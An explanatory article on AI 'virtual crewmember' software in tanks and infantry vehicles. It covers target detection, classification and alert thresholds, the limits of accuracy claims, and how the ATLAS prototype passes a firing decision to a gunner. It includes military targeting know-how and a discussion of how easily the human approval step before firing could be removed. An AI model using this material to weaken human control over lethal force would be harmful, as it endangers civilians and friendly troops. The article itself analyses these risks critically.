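# AI decision support as a virtual crewmember in armoured vehicles, and where human control stays

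## What is a virtual crewmember?

A virtual crewmember is software that takes over part of the work of a commander, gunner, driver or loader in a tank or other armoured fighting vehicle. Army officials and manufacturers use the phrase, but no technical standard defines it. The software typically scans images from the vehicle's cameras and heat-sensitive sights, marks and ranks possible targets, and helps to aim the gun or steer. Some versions also take spoken orders. Most of this software is decision support, meaning that it informs or recommends while a person still decides whether to fire.

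Suppose such a vehicle has stopped behind a low ridge with its hatches shut, so the crew can see outside only on screens. One screen shows the thermal picture from the gunner's sight, another shows camera views of the ground all around, and a third shows a map with the last reported positions of friendly units. The radio is busy. A tone sounds, and a box labelled "vehicle" appears on the thermal picture around a warm shape at the edge of a wood two kilometres away. One touch on the screen would swing the gun towards it. The map shows no friendly unit in that wood, but it was last updated four minutes ago. Somebody now has to decide whether the shape is a vehicle at all, whose it is, whether to fire at it, and whether the driver should stay put.

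### Who does what in a tank

An American tank has a crew of four, and the U.S. Army's manual for tank platoons, *ATP 3-20.15* (2012), sets out their duties. The commander directs the tank's movement, controls its fire and turns the gun roughly onto a target. To do this, the commander has to keep track of the whole situation using the sights, the radio and a digital display. The gunner searches for targets, aims, and fires the main gun and the machine gun beside it. The driver moves and halts the tank, and while driving keeps looking for cover in case the tank comes under fire. The loader feeds the main gun. Before an engagement, the loader also watches the rear, the sky and any likely source of guided missiles, and the Army suggests that platoon leaders consider giving this job to the second most experienced crew member.

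The loader does much besides loading, and some of that work remains when a machine loads the shells. According to *Tank Platoon*, an online summary of older American doctrine, the gunner in a tank with an automatic loader stows the ammunition and loads the machine gun, while the commander takes on more of the watch for aircraft and missiles. This is awkward because the crew already sees poorly when the hatches are shut. Closed hatches enlarge the blind area around the tank, which infantry can use to get close.

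The Bradley, the American vehicle that carries infantry into battle and fights alongside them, manages with a commander, a gunner and a driver.

### Why designers want fewer people

The main reason to remove a crew member is to save space. Each one needs at least 1.3 cubic metres, and armour gets heavier as the volume it encloses grows, according to *An Exploration of Integrated Ground Weapons Concepts for Armor/Anti-Armor Missions* (Steeb, Brendley and colleagues, 1991), a study for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Removing a person lets the designer build a lighter tank, or put thicker armour on one of the same weight.

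The smallest design put two people low in the hull under a remotely operated gun and had an estimated weight of 55 tons. The M1A1 Abrams of the time weighed 63 to 66 tons, but the comparison is rough because the new tank also eliminated the manned turret and carried a bigger gun. The three-person version of the same layout gives a better idea of the effect of one more crewmember, since it was 5.5 tons heavier and 30 inches longer.

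A smaller vehicle is cheaper and harder to hit, and fewer people are inside if it is hit. Breaking Defense's *Two Men & A Bot*, a 2020 article on the Bradley's planned successor, sets these gains against the lesson armies have drawn from battles since 1940 that small crews are easily overwhelmed. An effective vehicle has historically needed one person to watch only the path ahead, one to watch only the current target, and one to watch everywhere else. People still disagree about whether software can stand in for any of them.

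Steeb and colleagues trace the decline in tank crews from six to eight men in the early tanks of the First World War to five by the end of the Second, then to four, and to three in designs such as the Swedish S-tank and the Soviet T-64 and T-72. The fifth man usually operated a machine gun in the hull. Tank units objected to losing him, mostly because he helped with maintenance and sentry duty, but saving the space he took up mattered more. The loader was removed next, because a mechanism could do the heaviest part of the job. The remaining jobs are largely looking, steering and judging, which a loading mechanism can't do, so designers who wanted a crew of two had to turn to computers.

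### From the two-man tank to the "virtual crewmember"

Steeb and colleagues outlined the idea as early as 1991. They paired their small tanks with eight artificial intelligence modules for work such as navigation, assessing the situation, engaging targets and tracking supplies. The crew could override any of them. At first, automatic target recognition would only point out possible targets to the crew. The team didn't expect reliable automated driving in the period it was considering, and none of the modules would learn from experience. The team estimated that 10 to 15 megabytes of memory should be enough for the near term.

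An Army award abstract from the early 1990s, listed by Inknowvation, similarly proposes studying artificial intelligence for a two-man crew station. Only the commander and gunner would remain, so many tasks would have to become wholly or partly automatic to avoid overloading them. Lane (1993) wrote in *Crew Automation in Advanced Land Combat* that the Army would demonstrate by 2000 that it could cut the crew of a main battle tank from four to two.

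Mocnik and Lee (2003), in *CAT/RF Simulation Lessons Learned*, describe the projects that followed. Crewman's Associate, in the early to mid 1990s, aimed to show that two or three people could do all the tasks of an Abrams tank's four-person crew at least as quickly and precisely. It used a static simulator, and its designers assumed certain levels of automation. The next project moved the crew stations into a real vehicle, a Bradley hull without its turret, and had one person act as both commander and driver. Slides by TARDEC (2001), the Army's tank research centre, show the effort as a single line of development from a simulation in the 1990s to the Future Combat System, the family of vehicles the Army was then planning.

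The ambition is thus about three decades older than the label, which came into use around 2019 during a public relations problem. The Army had asked industry for ideas on ATLAS, a programme to help vehicle crews find and aim at targets. According to Tucker's *US Military Changing ‘Killing Machine’ Robo-tank Program After Controversy* (2019), the request described a system to "acquire, identify, and engage" targets at least three times faster than crews could by hand. The news site Quartz ran a headline about AI-powered killing machines, and the Army began rewording the request to stress human control. Breaking Defense's *ATLAS* (2019) offered "virtual crewman" as the more accurate description. Don Reago, the Army engineer in charge of the relevant laboratory, told the publication's reporter to think of an extra soldier in the tank.

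At first the virtual crewmember was an extra soldier on top of the usual crew, but the meaning soon shifted. In September 2019 the Army wanted the Bradley's successor to operate "eventually" with no more than two crew, according to MilitarySpot's *Next Generation Ground Combat Vehicle Key to Multi-domain Battle Operations* (2019). The following year a draft requirement set the crew at two. Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who led the modernisation effort, told Breaking Defense that the two soldiers would share gunning, driving and commanding with a "virtual crewmember". Raytheon Technologies' *Coming soon* (2021) then advertised a crew of two soldiers and an AI-powered virtual third.

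The term "virtual crewmember" covers two different plans. *Use of Crew Augmentation Techniques to Reduce Combat Crew Size* (2024), written by engineers on the Army's demonstrator programme, distinguishes between helping the same crew do more and having a smaller crew do at least as well as the full one did. Replacing a person is a much harder test for the software. If it fails, a full crew can go back to working as it did before, but a smaller crew has no one assigned to the job the software was doing.

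### Four kinds of aid

"Virtual crewmember" also lumps together several sorts of software that do different things and go wrong in different ways.

Perception aids help the crew to see. They include all-round cameras and, most importantly, aided target recognition (AiTR), which detects and labels possible targets in the sensor images for a person to judge. The box around the warm shape is an example of its output. Reago told Breaking Defense that the Army had always avoided the more common term "automated target recognition" because it plays down the human's role.

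A recommendation aid goes a step further. It might rank three detected objects by threat, or propose a route that stays out of sight of all three. The crew can ignore the ranking, but it still affects what they look at first, and in a fight they may not have time to look at much else.

Control aids move the sight, the gun or the vehicle. For the gunner, they mainly slew, which means turning a sight or gun towards a chosen object. For the driver, they follow waypoints and avoid collisions. Texas A&M University's *ISEN research advances human artificial intelligence synergy for combat vehicles* (2021) describes a project to combine automation with better driver displays so that crews can be smaller. "Decision support" fits control aids less well, because the software acts as well as advises. Slewing the gun also changes what the gunner sees through its sight, so an aiming aid also directs the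 gunner's attention.

Conversational interfaces let the crew give orders and ask questions by voice. Steeb and colleagues included speech recognition in their 1991 crew stations, with each user's voice profile on a cassette, and expected that crews would one day ask the vehicle for advice on tactics. A decade later, TARDEC (2001) planned trials of speech recognition with a crew doing several tasks at once. More recently, the Army included voice-based AI assistants and aided target recognition in a list of technical challenges for new crew stations (*Army to rely heavily on artificial intelligence (AI) in crew stations*, Military & Aerospace Electronics). A conversational interface mostly gives the crew access to the other aids, and its advice is no better than what those aids supply.

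Real products combine all of these kinds. A system that finds an object, ranks it and, after a spoken "yes", aims the gun at it uses every kind within a few seconds.

### Where decision support shades into an autonomous weapon

The kind of autonomous weapon that worries people selects and attacks targets by itself. Armoured vehicles may already carry a narrow version, an active protection system, which detects and intercepts an incoming missile or rocket, usually too fast for a person to approve. The virtual crewmember is used for targets that are vehicles or people, and the Army's position is that the gun doesn't fire at these until a soldier acts.

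Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a prominent critic of ATLAS, told Breaking Defense that the human approval step "could easily be eliminated", so he considered the system effectively a lethal autonomous weapon. The Army's engineers replied that they had no intention of building killer robots. The two statements are compatible, because Russell was talking about what somebody could do with the system later and the engineers were talking about their own intentions. Russell seems to be right on the technical point, since Breaking Defense concedes that a motor under software control could press even a purely mechanical trigger. Everything up to the trigger can be the same whether or not a person has to approve firing.

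The difference between them then depends mostly on design choices and rules, and the rules were looser than many people supposed. Army Undersecretary Ryan McCarthy said in 2019 that the Army's policy was to keep a human in the loop. But Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former Army Ranger, pointed out that the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons did not require one (Freedberg, 2019, *Fear & Loathing In AI*).

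The border can also blur without any change to the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's suggestion, or on the lack of one, instead of checking for oneself. A gunner shows it by firing as soon as the gun has swung onto the boxed shape, without first studying it through the sight. A human has then approved a shot that nobody has judged. Scharre thought that small details could encourage this bias. In his view, bright red cross-hairs around an object invite a shot, whereas yellow ones, together with training that holds soldiers accountable for mistakes, invite a second look.

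The word "select" is also hard to apply when the software draws up a short list and the gunner picks from it. The software has done part of the selecting, since anyone is much less likely to notice what it left off. This supports Russell's view that crews should actively identify targets themselves rather than wait for the machine to do it. The Army said it would keep training them to do so.

### The vocabulary of alerts and trust

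A few other terms come from research on how people work with machines, and the example of the vehicle behind the ridge can illustrate them.

Workload is the demand that concurrent tasks place on a person's attention, thinking, senses and hands. The gunner's workload rises if there is no loader, so they must answer the radio and monitor the rear camera while watching the warm shape.

Situation awareness means knowing what is around the vehicle, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For example, a commander may know that something warm is at the edge of the wood, that an enemy there would cover the road, and that it will probably have a clear shot once the commander's own vehicle crosses the ridge. A label on the screen that reads "vehicle" gives the commander only the beginning of this awareness.

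The tone and the box together are an alert, which the software uses to point the crew to an object. A false alarm is an alert where there is no target, for example when the warm shape is a sheet-metal barn roof in the sun. A miss is a failure to alert the crew to a target, such as a tank under netting fifty metres to the left of the barn. A miss is harder for the crew to notice than a false alarm, because the screen looks the same as it would if the wood were empty.

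Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the aid is in the situation at hand. If the software is good at picking out vehicles on open ground but poor in smoke, a gunner with calibrated trust relies on the boxes the software draws while the air is clear and searches the picture by eye when smoke drifts across it. The gunner therefore has to know the software's weaknesses, which depend a good deal on how it finds and labels objects.

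## How does the software find, classify and rank targets?

Software has to pick a warm shape out of the thermal image, follow it from frame to frame and label it before a box can appear around it. Different programs do these jobs, and only some of them use machine learning. DigitalCrew, which the defence company Thales offers for armoured vehicles, is a good example because Thales has been fairly open about which method does each job. The package grew out of doctoral research, and Thales showed an early version at an arms fair in 2017, according to the *Thales Case Study* of UDRC, a British university programme for defence research. Thales doesn't aim to replace operators with it, according to UK Defence Journal's *Thales are teaching machines to think in Glasgow*.

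### From the sensor to a label

The software gets its pictures from sights such as Thales's Panoramic Above Armour Gimbal, a sensor head that usually sits on a mast. It holds daylight colour cameras, a thermal imager, a short-wave infrared sensor and a laser rangefinder, according to Shephard Media's *Thales adds DigitalCrew to panoramic gimbal for new generation tracking and identification*. Some vehicles now carry more sensors than a crew can watch. Stewart Macpherson, Thales's head of digital strategy, told Cranny-Evans (2026, *From man to machine*) that Ajax, a British reconnaissance vehicle, has 28.

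DigitalCrew detects objects with fixed rules. It marks any cluster of hot pixels against a cold background, and anything that moves. It doesn't have to be trained on examples, so it can detect a type of vehicle that no one has ever photographed. But this step establishes only that something is warm or moving, so the software can also mark a cow or a campfire, and it may miss a tank with a cold engine because the tank doesn't stand out enough.

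A tracker then links the shape in one frame to the same shape in the next. If the gunner selects the shape, the aiming mark stays on it and the weapon follows. Thales recommends this especially for drones, which people find hard to follow by hand. Another version tracks several objects at once. Thales developed the detector and tracker for Ajax from conventional mathematics, without machine learning, which makes their mistakes easier to explain, though not necessarily rarer. A tracker can still lose an object that passes behind trees, or pick up a different one on the far side.

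DigitalCrew classifies the object with a neural network, a machine-learning program with a very large number of adjustable values. Engineers show it labelled images and adjust the values until its output matches the labels. The network can then give a new image a label and a confidence score. Thales mentions people, vehicles, drones and subdivisions of these as possible labels. The available labels depend entirely on the training images, so a network trained without a "tractor" label will either call a tractor something else or ignore it.

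DigitalCrew can also stitch images together. For example, as a sight turns through a full circle, the software can join the frames into a panorama and overlay the classifier's labels. This helps the crew see where a wood lies in relation to a road. Each part of the panorama dates from the last time the sight pointed that way, so the view isn't live in every direction.

Ranking the objects by threat is the least finished part. Cranny-Evans lists threat assessment among several tools at a low "technology readiness level", meaning they are still far from service use. Thales was still developing the function in January 2026, as Rozouvan (2026) reported in *IAV 2026*. Thales plans to assess each object by its type and whether it is moving towards or away from the vehicle, according to Macpherson's *Thales’ DigitalCrew® enables the modern soldier to fight faster and smarter*. Those two criteria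 leave out a lot. A stationary tank in a wood with its gun pointing at the road is more dangerous than a truck driving up the road, but only the truck is approaching. Classification errors also affect the ranking, so a pickup labelled "tank" moves up the list. Yet crews may need ranking more than anything else in the package, as Macpherson told Rozouvan that just giving them a picture with boxes in it would overwhelm them.

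Another immature tool estimates distance without a laser. Crews want it because an enemy vehicle may have sensors that detect a laser beam. The tool compares an object's real width with the angle it spans, so an object three metres wide that spans 1.5 milliradians, about a twelfth of a degree, must be 2,000 metres away. Someone or something has to supply the real width. If the software gets it from the label, and labels a two-metre-wide car as a three-metre-wide tank, the estimate will be 50 per cent too long. In 2019 a Thales representative told Janes that Digital Crew could use an object's bearing and apparent size to locate it to within 2.5 metres, so it is a little surprising that the same function is among the low-readiness tools seven years later.

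### Setting the alert threshold

Many of the software's labels will have low confidence scores, so developers set a threshold, and the software sounds a tone to alert the crew only when a label's score is above it.

Tim Reese of General Dynamics Land Systems, which makes the Abrams, gave an example of such a score in The National Interest's *Will AI Targeting Make Tank Gunners Obsolete?*. The software might report a "Russian T 72" with 80 per cent confidence. A gunner would naturally take this to mean that the label has a four in five chance of being right. That interpretation is correct only if the developers have calibrated the score, by checking that about 80 out of every 100 labels with that score are right, and only in conditions like those of the check.

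Where to set the alert threshold depends on what share of the detected objects are hostile. Suppose, for illustration, that the sensors detect 1,000 objects, 20 of them hostile, and that the software gives an alert for 95 per cent of the hostile objects and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. These rates are generous, because they assume that the software can tell hostile objects from harmless ones by their appearance. The crew would get 19 correct alerts and 49 false alarms (5 per cent of 980), so only 28 per cent of the 68 alerts would be correct.

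Raising the threshold reduces both false alarms and true alerts. If the software at a higher threshold gives alerts for 80 per cent of hostile objects and 1 per cent of harmless ones, the crew gets 16 true alerts and about 10 false alarms, so about 62 per cent of the alerts are right. But the software misses four hostile objects instead of one, and a single missed tank can destroy the vehicle. Only a better classifier or a better picture would reduce both kinds of error.

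In general, the share of alerts that are right is *hd* / (*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*), where *h* is the share of objects that are hostile, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. Because this share depends on *h*, the same software can look excellent in one place and poor in another. If 500 of the 1,000 objects are hostile, the first threshold gives 475 true alerts and 25 false alarms, so 95 per cent of the alerts are right. A test set with many tanks resembles this second case, while the conditions for a vehicle watching over farms, animals and civilian traffic are much closer to the first case, in which few objects are hostile.

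### The claim of 98 per cent accuracy

The National Interest's *The Bradley Fighting Vehicle Is Getting a Deadly Upgrade*, first published in March 2021, raises the possibility that the U.S. Army's AiTR software could identify enemy targets in milliseconds with 98 per cent accuracy. General John Murray, then head of the Army's modernisation command, is quoted later in the article making a more careful claim. He said that 98 per cent was "not unimaginable" with proper training and the right, uncorrupted data. He was expressing a conditional hope rather than reporting a test result.

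Even if someone did measure 98 per cent, the meaning of the figure would depend on what they counted. Murray described an algorithm that decides whether something is a target or not, so the obvious measure is the share of all objects it classifies correctly. In the illustration above, the software with the higher threshold correctly classifies 16 hostile and about 970 harmless objects out of 1,000. That is 98.6 per cent accuracy, slightly better than Murray's figure, even though the software misses a fifth of the hostile objects. Software that never gave an alert would score exactly 98 per cent, because 980 of the objects are harmless.

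Perhaps he meant, more strictly, that the software would detect 98 per cent of hostile objects and correctly ignore 98 per cent of harmless ones. If 20 of 1,000 objects were hostile, even software this good would give about as many false alarms as true alerts (19.6 of each, on average), so a gunner who got an alert would have an even chance of looking at an enemy.

Murray didn't say which objects he meant or under what viewing conditions. The same article quotes a request the Army had sent to industry the year before, asking for help with targets that are partly concealed or in tree lines, unpredictable surroundings, and a shortage of relevant data. The Army also wanted better detection and false alarm rates on infrared images, which gunners rely on at night. It probably didn't then have 98 per cent on hidden vehicles.

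### Why results fall outside the test

Results from 2025 and 2026 show how far a detector's score can drop when the pictures change. Researchers usually report this score as mean average precision (mAP). A box drawn by the software counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the real object enough. mAP combines the share of objects the software finds with the share of its boxes that are correct, across all confidence thresholds, and then averages the result over the types of object. A perfect detector gets 100 per cent, but the score isn't the percentage of correct answers. Scores from studies that require different amounts of overlap aren't directly comparable.

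Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025), in *YOLOatr*, adapted a popular detector to thermal images of four vehicles, using recordings that the U.S. Army had made in a desert. After training on images taken at 1 to 2.5 kilometres, the detector scored 99.6 per cent on other images from those distances, even higher than Murray's figure. At 3 kilometres it scored 37.7 per cent. It found 44 per cent of the vehicles there, and about half of its labels were right. Its score at that distance was highest for the T-72 tank, at 62.2 per cent, and only 16.3 per cent for the pickup truck.

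A vehicle looks smaller and blurrier from an extra half a kilometre away, but how the Army filmed the vehicles probably also explains part of the gap. For each vehicle at each distance, the collection has one minute-long film by day and another by night, each showing the vehicle driving in a circle. The test images at the distances used in training therefore came from the same films as the training images. A detector can do very well on such a test without learning much that would help it in a different location.

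More varied training images would help, but armies keep most of their own secret, and photographs from the internet are a poor substitute. Safdar and colleagues found that a network pretrained on colour photographs performed slightly worse on thermal images than one trained from scratch.

In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of ready-made civilian detectors on 3,316 frames of new footage from military sites in France and Norway, some of it with snow, rain or trees in the way. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, not identify the type of vehicle. The best scored just under 30 per cent. On a stricter measure, none got much above 8 per cent for objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, which is how a distant vehicle appears. The scores are a bit harsh, because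 a detector sometimes lost credit for leaving a tank's gun barrel out of the box, which wouldn't matter to a gunner. Still, the team concluded that developers need military training images. Extra training on civilian drone footage improved results for views from the air but worsened them for views from the ground.

Camouflage makes vehicles harder to identify even at close range. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. It scored 86.6 per cent on similar photographs but 56.8 on vehicles with branches, nets or special camouflage covers. Most of these pictures were close-ups, so the difficulty lay mainly in telling one type from another. The researchers then used image-generating software to add camouflage to copies of the training photographs.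 This raised the score to 69.9, recovering a little under half of the loss without the need to find and photograph hidden vehicles. Simply laying black bars across the training photographs raised it to 62.6.

A decoy imitates the features the software is built to detect. An inflatable tank with a heater inside is warm enough for a rule-based detector and has the right outline for a classifier. A more realistic decoy should get a higher confidence score. The tests by Safdar, Liezenga and Stein used images of real vehicles, so their scores don't show how often a decoy would succeed.

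Vehicle types missing from the training images can unintentionally cause a similar problem. A classifier typically divides its confidence among the labels it has, so it may assign most of it to "T-72" when an unfamiliar vehicle looks similar. *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes this overconfidence as a general problem when unknown objects resemble known ones. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) reports that, on a standard collection of bird photographs, one classifier wrongly accepted 16 per cent of the birds from unfamiliar species as belonging to a species from its training. The figure was 44 per cent among the unfamiliar birds with a confidence score of at least 0.9. The rate for military vehicles could be higher or lower, but a gunner can't assume that a high score rules out a vehicle type missing from the training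 images.

Accuracy also varies with weather and picture quality. Rain, sun and the time of day all change the contrast between a warm vehicle and the ground behind it. Thales says it tested DigitalCrew successfully in a Middle Eastern desert in 2024 (Janes, 2025), but "successfully" is the company's description, not a detection rate. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) gives rates for real wartime footage. It tested one general-purpose classifier, without special training, on vehicles from three public videos from Ukraine. The classifier named the right class of vehicle 81 per cent of the time in one video, 88 per cent in another and 45 per cent in the third, a difference the paper attributes to video quality. An average across the three videos wouldn't help a crew judge in advance how accurate the classifier would be in its own conditions.

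### Training on wrecks: Ivy Sting 2

In November 2025, during the Ivy Sting 2 exercise at Fort Carson, Colorado, the U.S. Army trained the software on the same objects it would have to recognise. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commanded the division involved, told reporters that his team had spent a week teaching AI models to recognise "hulks", the old vehicles on the range that soldiers shoot at. A Ghost-X drone supplied the video, according to ASDNews' *How NGC2 Is Expanding the Battlefield Network at Ivy Sting 2* (2025). Ellis explained in Breaking Defense's *‘That’s a tank’* (2025) that when the software labelled a hulk as a tank, the label started the process of ordering artillery fire.

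A reporter asked Ellis how much faster this was and how well the software had identified targets. Ellis said it was faster but that he had no measurement. According to the transcript in the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025), the team had proved the concept against one target and knew roughly where it was beforehand. The team had yet to tell several targets apart. The exercise is good evidence that soldiers and engineers can adapt a model to a particular place within a week, which would be valuable in a war where new vehicles and camouflage keep appearing. But it was a very easy test of accuracy, because the targets were familiar wrecks on a familiar range and no enemy was trying to hide them.

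Joseph Welch, the official in charge of the wider programme, argued at the same briefing that soldiers can reject false targets quickly because the software has already shown them where to look. That seems right when staff at a command post have a handful to check, but it is less convincing when a gunner who is also answering the radio has 49.

Army commanders expanded their use of AiTR at a division-wide exercise in 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale*. The Army's sensor laboratory has also tested its own version for drones with an operational unit and plans a live flight test in Arizona, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*. The laboratory trains its models on images from a range of environments so that they can find camouflaged targets in poor conditions. This training is a sensible response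 to the failures that researchers have measured, but wider use alone doesn't show that the software has become more accurate.

### The limits of an old computer

At Ivy Sting 2, the drone sent its video to the cloud, where the AI models processed it. A tank crew can't count on such a connection in battle, so the software has to run inside the vehicle, on a computer that may be ten years old.

Macpherson told Cranny-Evans that Thales had designed DigitalCrew's building blocks for equipment the army already has, including ordinary office-computer processors. The rule-based parts run well enough on these. Neural networks need a huge number of simple calculations done at the same time, which graphics processors (GPUs) are good at. Macpherson said that machine learning on an ordinary processor will have difficulty handling enough frames per second to be useful.

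Frame rate matters most against fast targets. In May 2026 the Pentagon asked industry for AiTR to help gunners shoot down drones with the remotely operated guns on many of its vehicles, according to Military Times' *Pentagon turns to AI targeting to help troops shoot drones* (2026). The Pentagon wanted the system to detect drones beyond 600 metres and handle speeds of at least 30 metres per second. At that speed, a drone flying straight at the vehicle goes from 600 metres away to 100 in about 17 seconds. It moves one metre between frames if the computer processes 30 frames per second, but 15 metres if the computer processes only two, and the tracker may well lose it.

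Engineers can shrink a network, for instance by storing its values with fewer digits, but this can make it less accurate. Liezenga and colleagues found that larger models generally did better on their military footage, so a vehicle that has to use a small one may get worse results. Published scores may also come from a larger network running on better hardware than the vehicle's. Safdar and colleagues, for example, processed each image in only 4.5 milliseconds, but they used a graphics card made for data centres.

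Armoured vehicles have little spare space or power for a new computer, and the army may have to test and approve the whole system again after fitting one. Macpherson said that the chipmaker Nvidia will support its GPUs for only five years, while armies keep tanks for decades. He suggests using the spare capacity of the rugged computers that already come with Thales's sights, which is plausible but would also benefit Thales.

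### What a correct label leaves open

Even if the software correctly labels the warm shape at the edge of the wood as a T-72, the crew doesn't know whose it is. Russia, Ukraine and many other countries use T-72s. Reese's example of a "Russian T 72" combines the type and the owner, but the vehicle's outline is evidence only for the type. At two kilometres, a thermal picture is unlikely to show a flag or a painted marking, and the crew's map of friendly units is four minutes old.

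The tank may also be empty, or its crew may be trying to surrender. The software correctly labelled the hulks at Fort Carson as tanks, but they were no threat to anyone. On a battlefield full of burnt-out vehicles, correct labels like these could draw a gunner's attention to one wreck after another.

People are even harder to classify. Reese said that the software could tell a civilian carrying logs from a soldier with an anti-tank missile, but this is a manufacturer's claim and he gave no test result. Even if the software can tell logs from a missile, that isn't enough to identify a civilian, because soldiers carry logs too, and a person with nothing in their hands may be a farmer or an artillery observer. Liezenga and colleagues, whose detectors put tanks and family cars into a single "vehicle" class, say that a human operator would have to judge the threat.

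Brigadier General Coffman told The National Interest that enemies may shoot on "detect" but American forces "shoot on 'identify'". If identifying a target includes knowing that it is hostile, even a perfect classifier cannot do it alone. Identification also requires recent reports of where friendly units are, knowledge of what the vehicle is doing, and someone who can put these together with the picture.

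## Who decides at each step between detection and firing?

The U.S. Army's ATLAS programme, which prompted headlines about killing machines in 2019, is a useful example of how software and a gunner can share an engagement, because the Army let reporters try a prototype in October 2020. By then, the Army had changed "Automated" to "Aided" in the programme's full name, making it the "Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System".

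The prototype stood on a range at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland and combined three projects, according to Breaking Defense's *One touch, one kill* (2020). ATLAS recognised targets, an experimental fire control system replaced the gunner's usual switches and scopes with a touchscreen, and an unmanned turret carried a 50 mm cannon. The crew sat in a second vehicle, connected to the gun by long cables. The news site C4ISRNET reported that the Army had put the crew there for safety during upcoming firing trials. Officials stressed that ATLAS could work with other vehicles and turrets.

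### From the scan to a list of pictures

Suppose the vehicle behind the ridge has ATLAS. An infrared sensor on top of the turret rotates constantly, and the software searches its images for possible targets. The crew doesn't direct this search, but they can switch ATLAS off. They can also search for themselves while it runs, using the same images or opening a hatch to look out. The software can find only what the sensor picks up, so it misses anything behind a hill and anything that doesn't stand out in infrared. ATLAS's engineers hoped to add radar later.

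When the software detects a possible target, it takes a still picture and adds it as a small black-and-white close-up to a column on the left of the touchscreen. The pictures that Breaking Defense's reporter saw there showed dummy infantry, dummy vehicles and a real pick-up truck.

The engineers told Breaking Defense in 2019 that crews would be able to delete objects they didn't consider threats and add others to the list. Deleting is much easier than adding, because the gunner only has to look at the column to rule out the pick-up, but someone has to find a tank under netting without the software's help before adding it.

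A close-up also leaves out most of the surroundings. It may show a truck clearly, but not the petrol station where it is parked or the ten similar trucks behind it. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who criticised ATLAS, gave a truck stop's car park as an example of where the software would struggle, with many kinds of vehicles and people moving close together.

The engineers tried to call the items on the list "objects of interest" and had to stop themselves from saying "targets". Don Reago, who ran the laboratory, said the software might report a person who appears to be carrying a weapon, but the soldier would have to judge whether that person was hostile. The engineers' tendency to say "targets" is understandable, because the crew uses the list to choose what to point a cannon at.

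The 2020 prototype didn't rank the pictures, so the crew chose the order in which to deal with them. The engineers planned to add a program that would identify the biggest threats for the crew. This would save time, but it would also shift much of the choice about what to deal with first from the gunner to the software.

### One touch aims the gun

The gunner releases a safety and touches the picture of the warm shape to look at it more closely. The turret turns to point the gun at the middle of the object, and the main part of the screen shows what the gun is aiming at.

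The gunsight gives the crew its most detailed view, so the gunner has to aim at an object to examine it properly. Checking whether a shape is a tank or a barn roof therefore also completes most of the steps towards shooting it. The gunner can still turn away, but the best chance to discover a mistake comes when firing is the only step left.

The touch also replaces the gunner's previous view. *Army researchers, Soldiers test new sensor capabilities* (Snyder, 2021) reports that soldiers who tried a virtual version of ATLAS complained that they easily lost track of where they had been searching. The laboratory responded by adding a function that returns the view to its previous position. This small change matters because the gunner's own search is the main way to find a target that the software has missed.

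While the gun is turning, the fire control system chooses the ammunition. When Breaking Defense's reporter touched a picture of infantry, the system selected a burst of explosive shells and set their detonation points to match the shape of the group. According to Army scientists, two well-placed airbursts can kill as many infantry as 96 non-explosive rounds. For a vehicle, the system recommended a single armour-piercing round. It also had settings for helicopters and for buildings, where the shell explodes after going through the wall.

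The gunner can change the default firing settings, but will probably accept them when in a hurry. A wrong label can therefore affect how the gun fires as well as where it points. If the software labels a group of farm workers as infantry, the default is a burst that covers the whole group.

Finally, the gunner looks at the object through the sight and either fires, changes the settings or leaves it alone. The gunner should check whose tank it is at this point. The prototype had no link to the wider battlefield network, so the gunner would have to compare the view with the map of friendly units, which in this case is four minutes old. C4ISRNET reported that the whole sequence from detection to firing can take just seconds.

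Apart from taking off the safety, the gunner only has to touch a picture and fire. Correcting the list, changing the ammunition and studying the object are optional. Automation bias or lack of time may lead a gunner to fire without studying the object.

### The switch that fires the gun

In 2019 the Army's main assurance about ATLAS was a physical safeguard. Bob Stephan, the project officer at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey, told Breaking Defense that a soldier would have to press a palm switch to start firing. Unless someone pressed it, the firing pin would never reach the weapon. An error in the recognition software could still aim the gun at a school bus, but it couldn't fire the shell.

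How this works is harder to see with an unmanned turret than when the gunner sits next to the gun, because the crew's order to fire has to reach the gun as a signal. Engineers can wire the firing switch in two ways that would feel the same to the gunner. In one, the firing circuit stays open until a soldier presses the switch, whatever the software does. In the other, the signal goes through the computer that aims the gun, so the crew depends on that computer not to fire until the switch is pressed.

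This will matter more in future vehicles. The Bradley's planned successor, now called the XM30, should have a 50 mm cannon in a remotely controlled turret, according to Popular Science's *The Army's next armored troop transport will have AI target recognition*. An inspector would need to see the wiring diagram as well as the switch to judge how good its safeguard is.

### When the commander aims for the gunner

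The engineers compared ATLAS to the way an Abrams crew already works. The commander swings the turret towards a threat. The gunner then puts the cross-hairs on the target, chooses the cannon or the machine gun, sets the computer for the loaded ammunition, measures the distance with a laser and fires. Gunners repeat these steps for every target, and they learn to find the switches by touch so they can keep looking through the sight.

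The comparison is partly fair. An Abrams gunner already fires at targets that someone else has found and turned the gun toward, but the gunner still takes the final look through the sight. ATLAS leaves the gunner with more choice, because it shows several pictures while a commander usually hands over one target.

But a human commander has also thought about the target. They may have heard on the radio that a friendly platoon is heading for the wood, and if the gunner asks why they think the shape is an enemy, they can answer. The software provides a picture without reasons. With a human commander, two people have considered the object by the time the gun fires.

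A full crew using ATLAS would keep that second person. But Breaking Defense reported from Aberdeen that the Army also wanted AI to let one soldier do the work of both commander and gunner. That soldier would touch the picture, look through the sight and fire, with nobody else to object. The engineers' comparison therefore works if ATLAS is added to today's Abrams crew, but not if it is used to make the crew smaller.

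### How easily could someone remove the approval?

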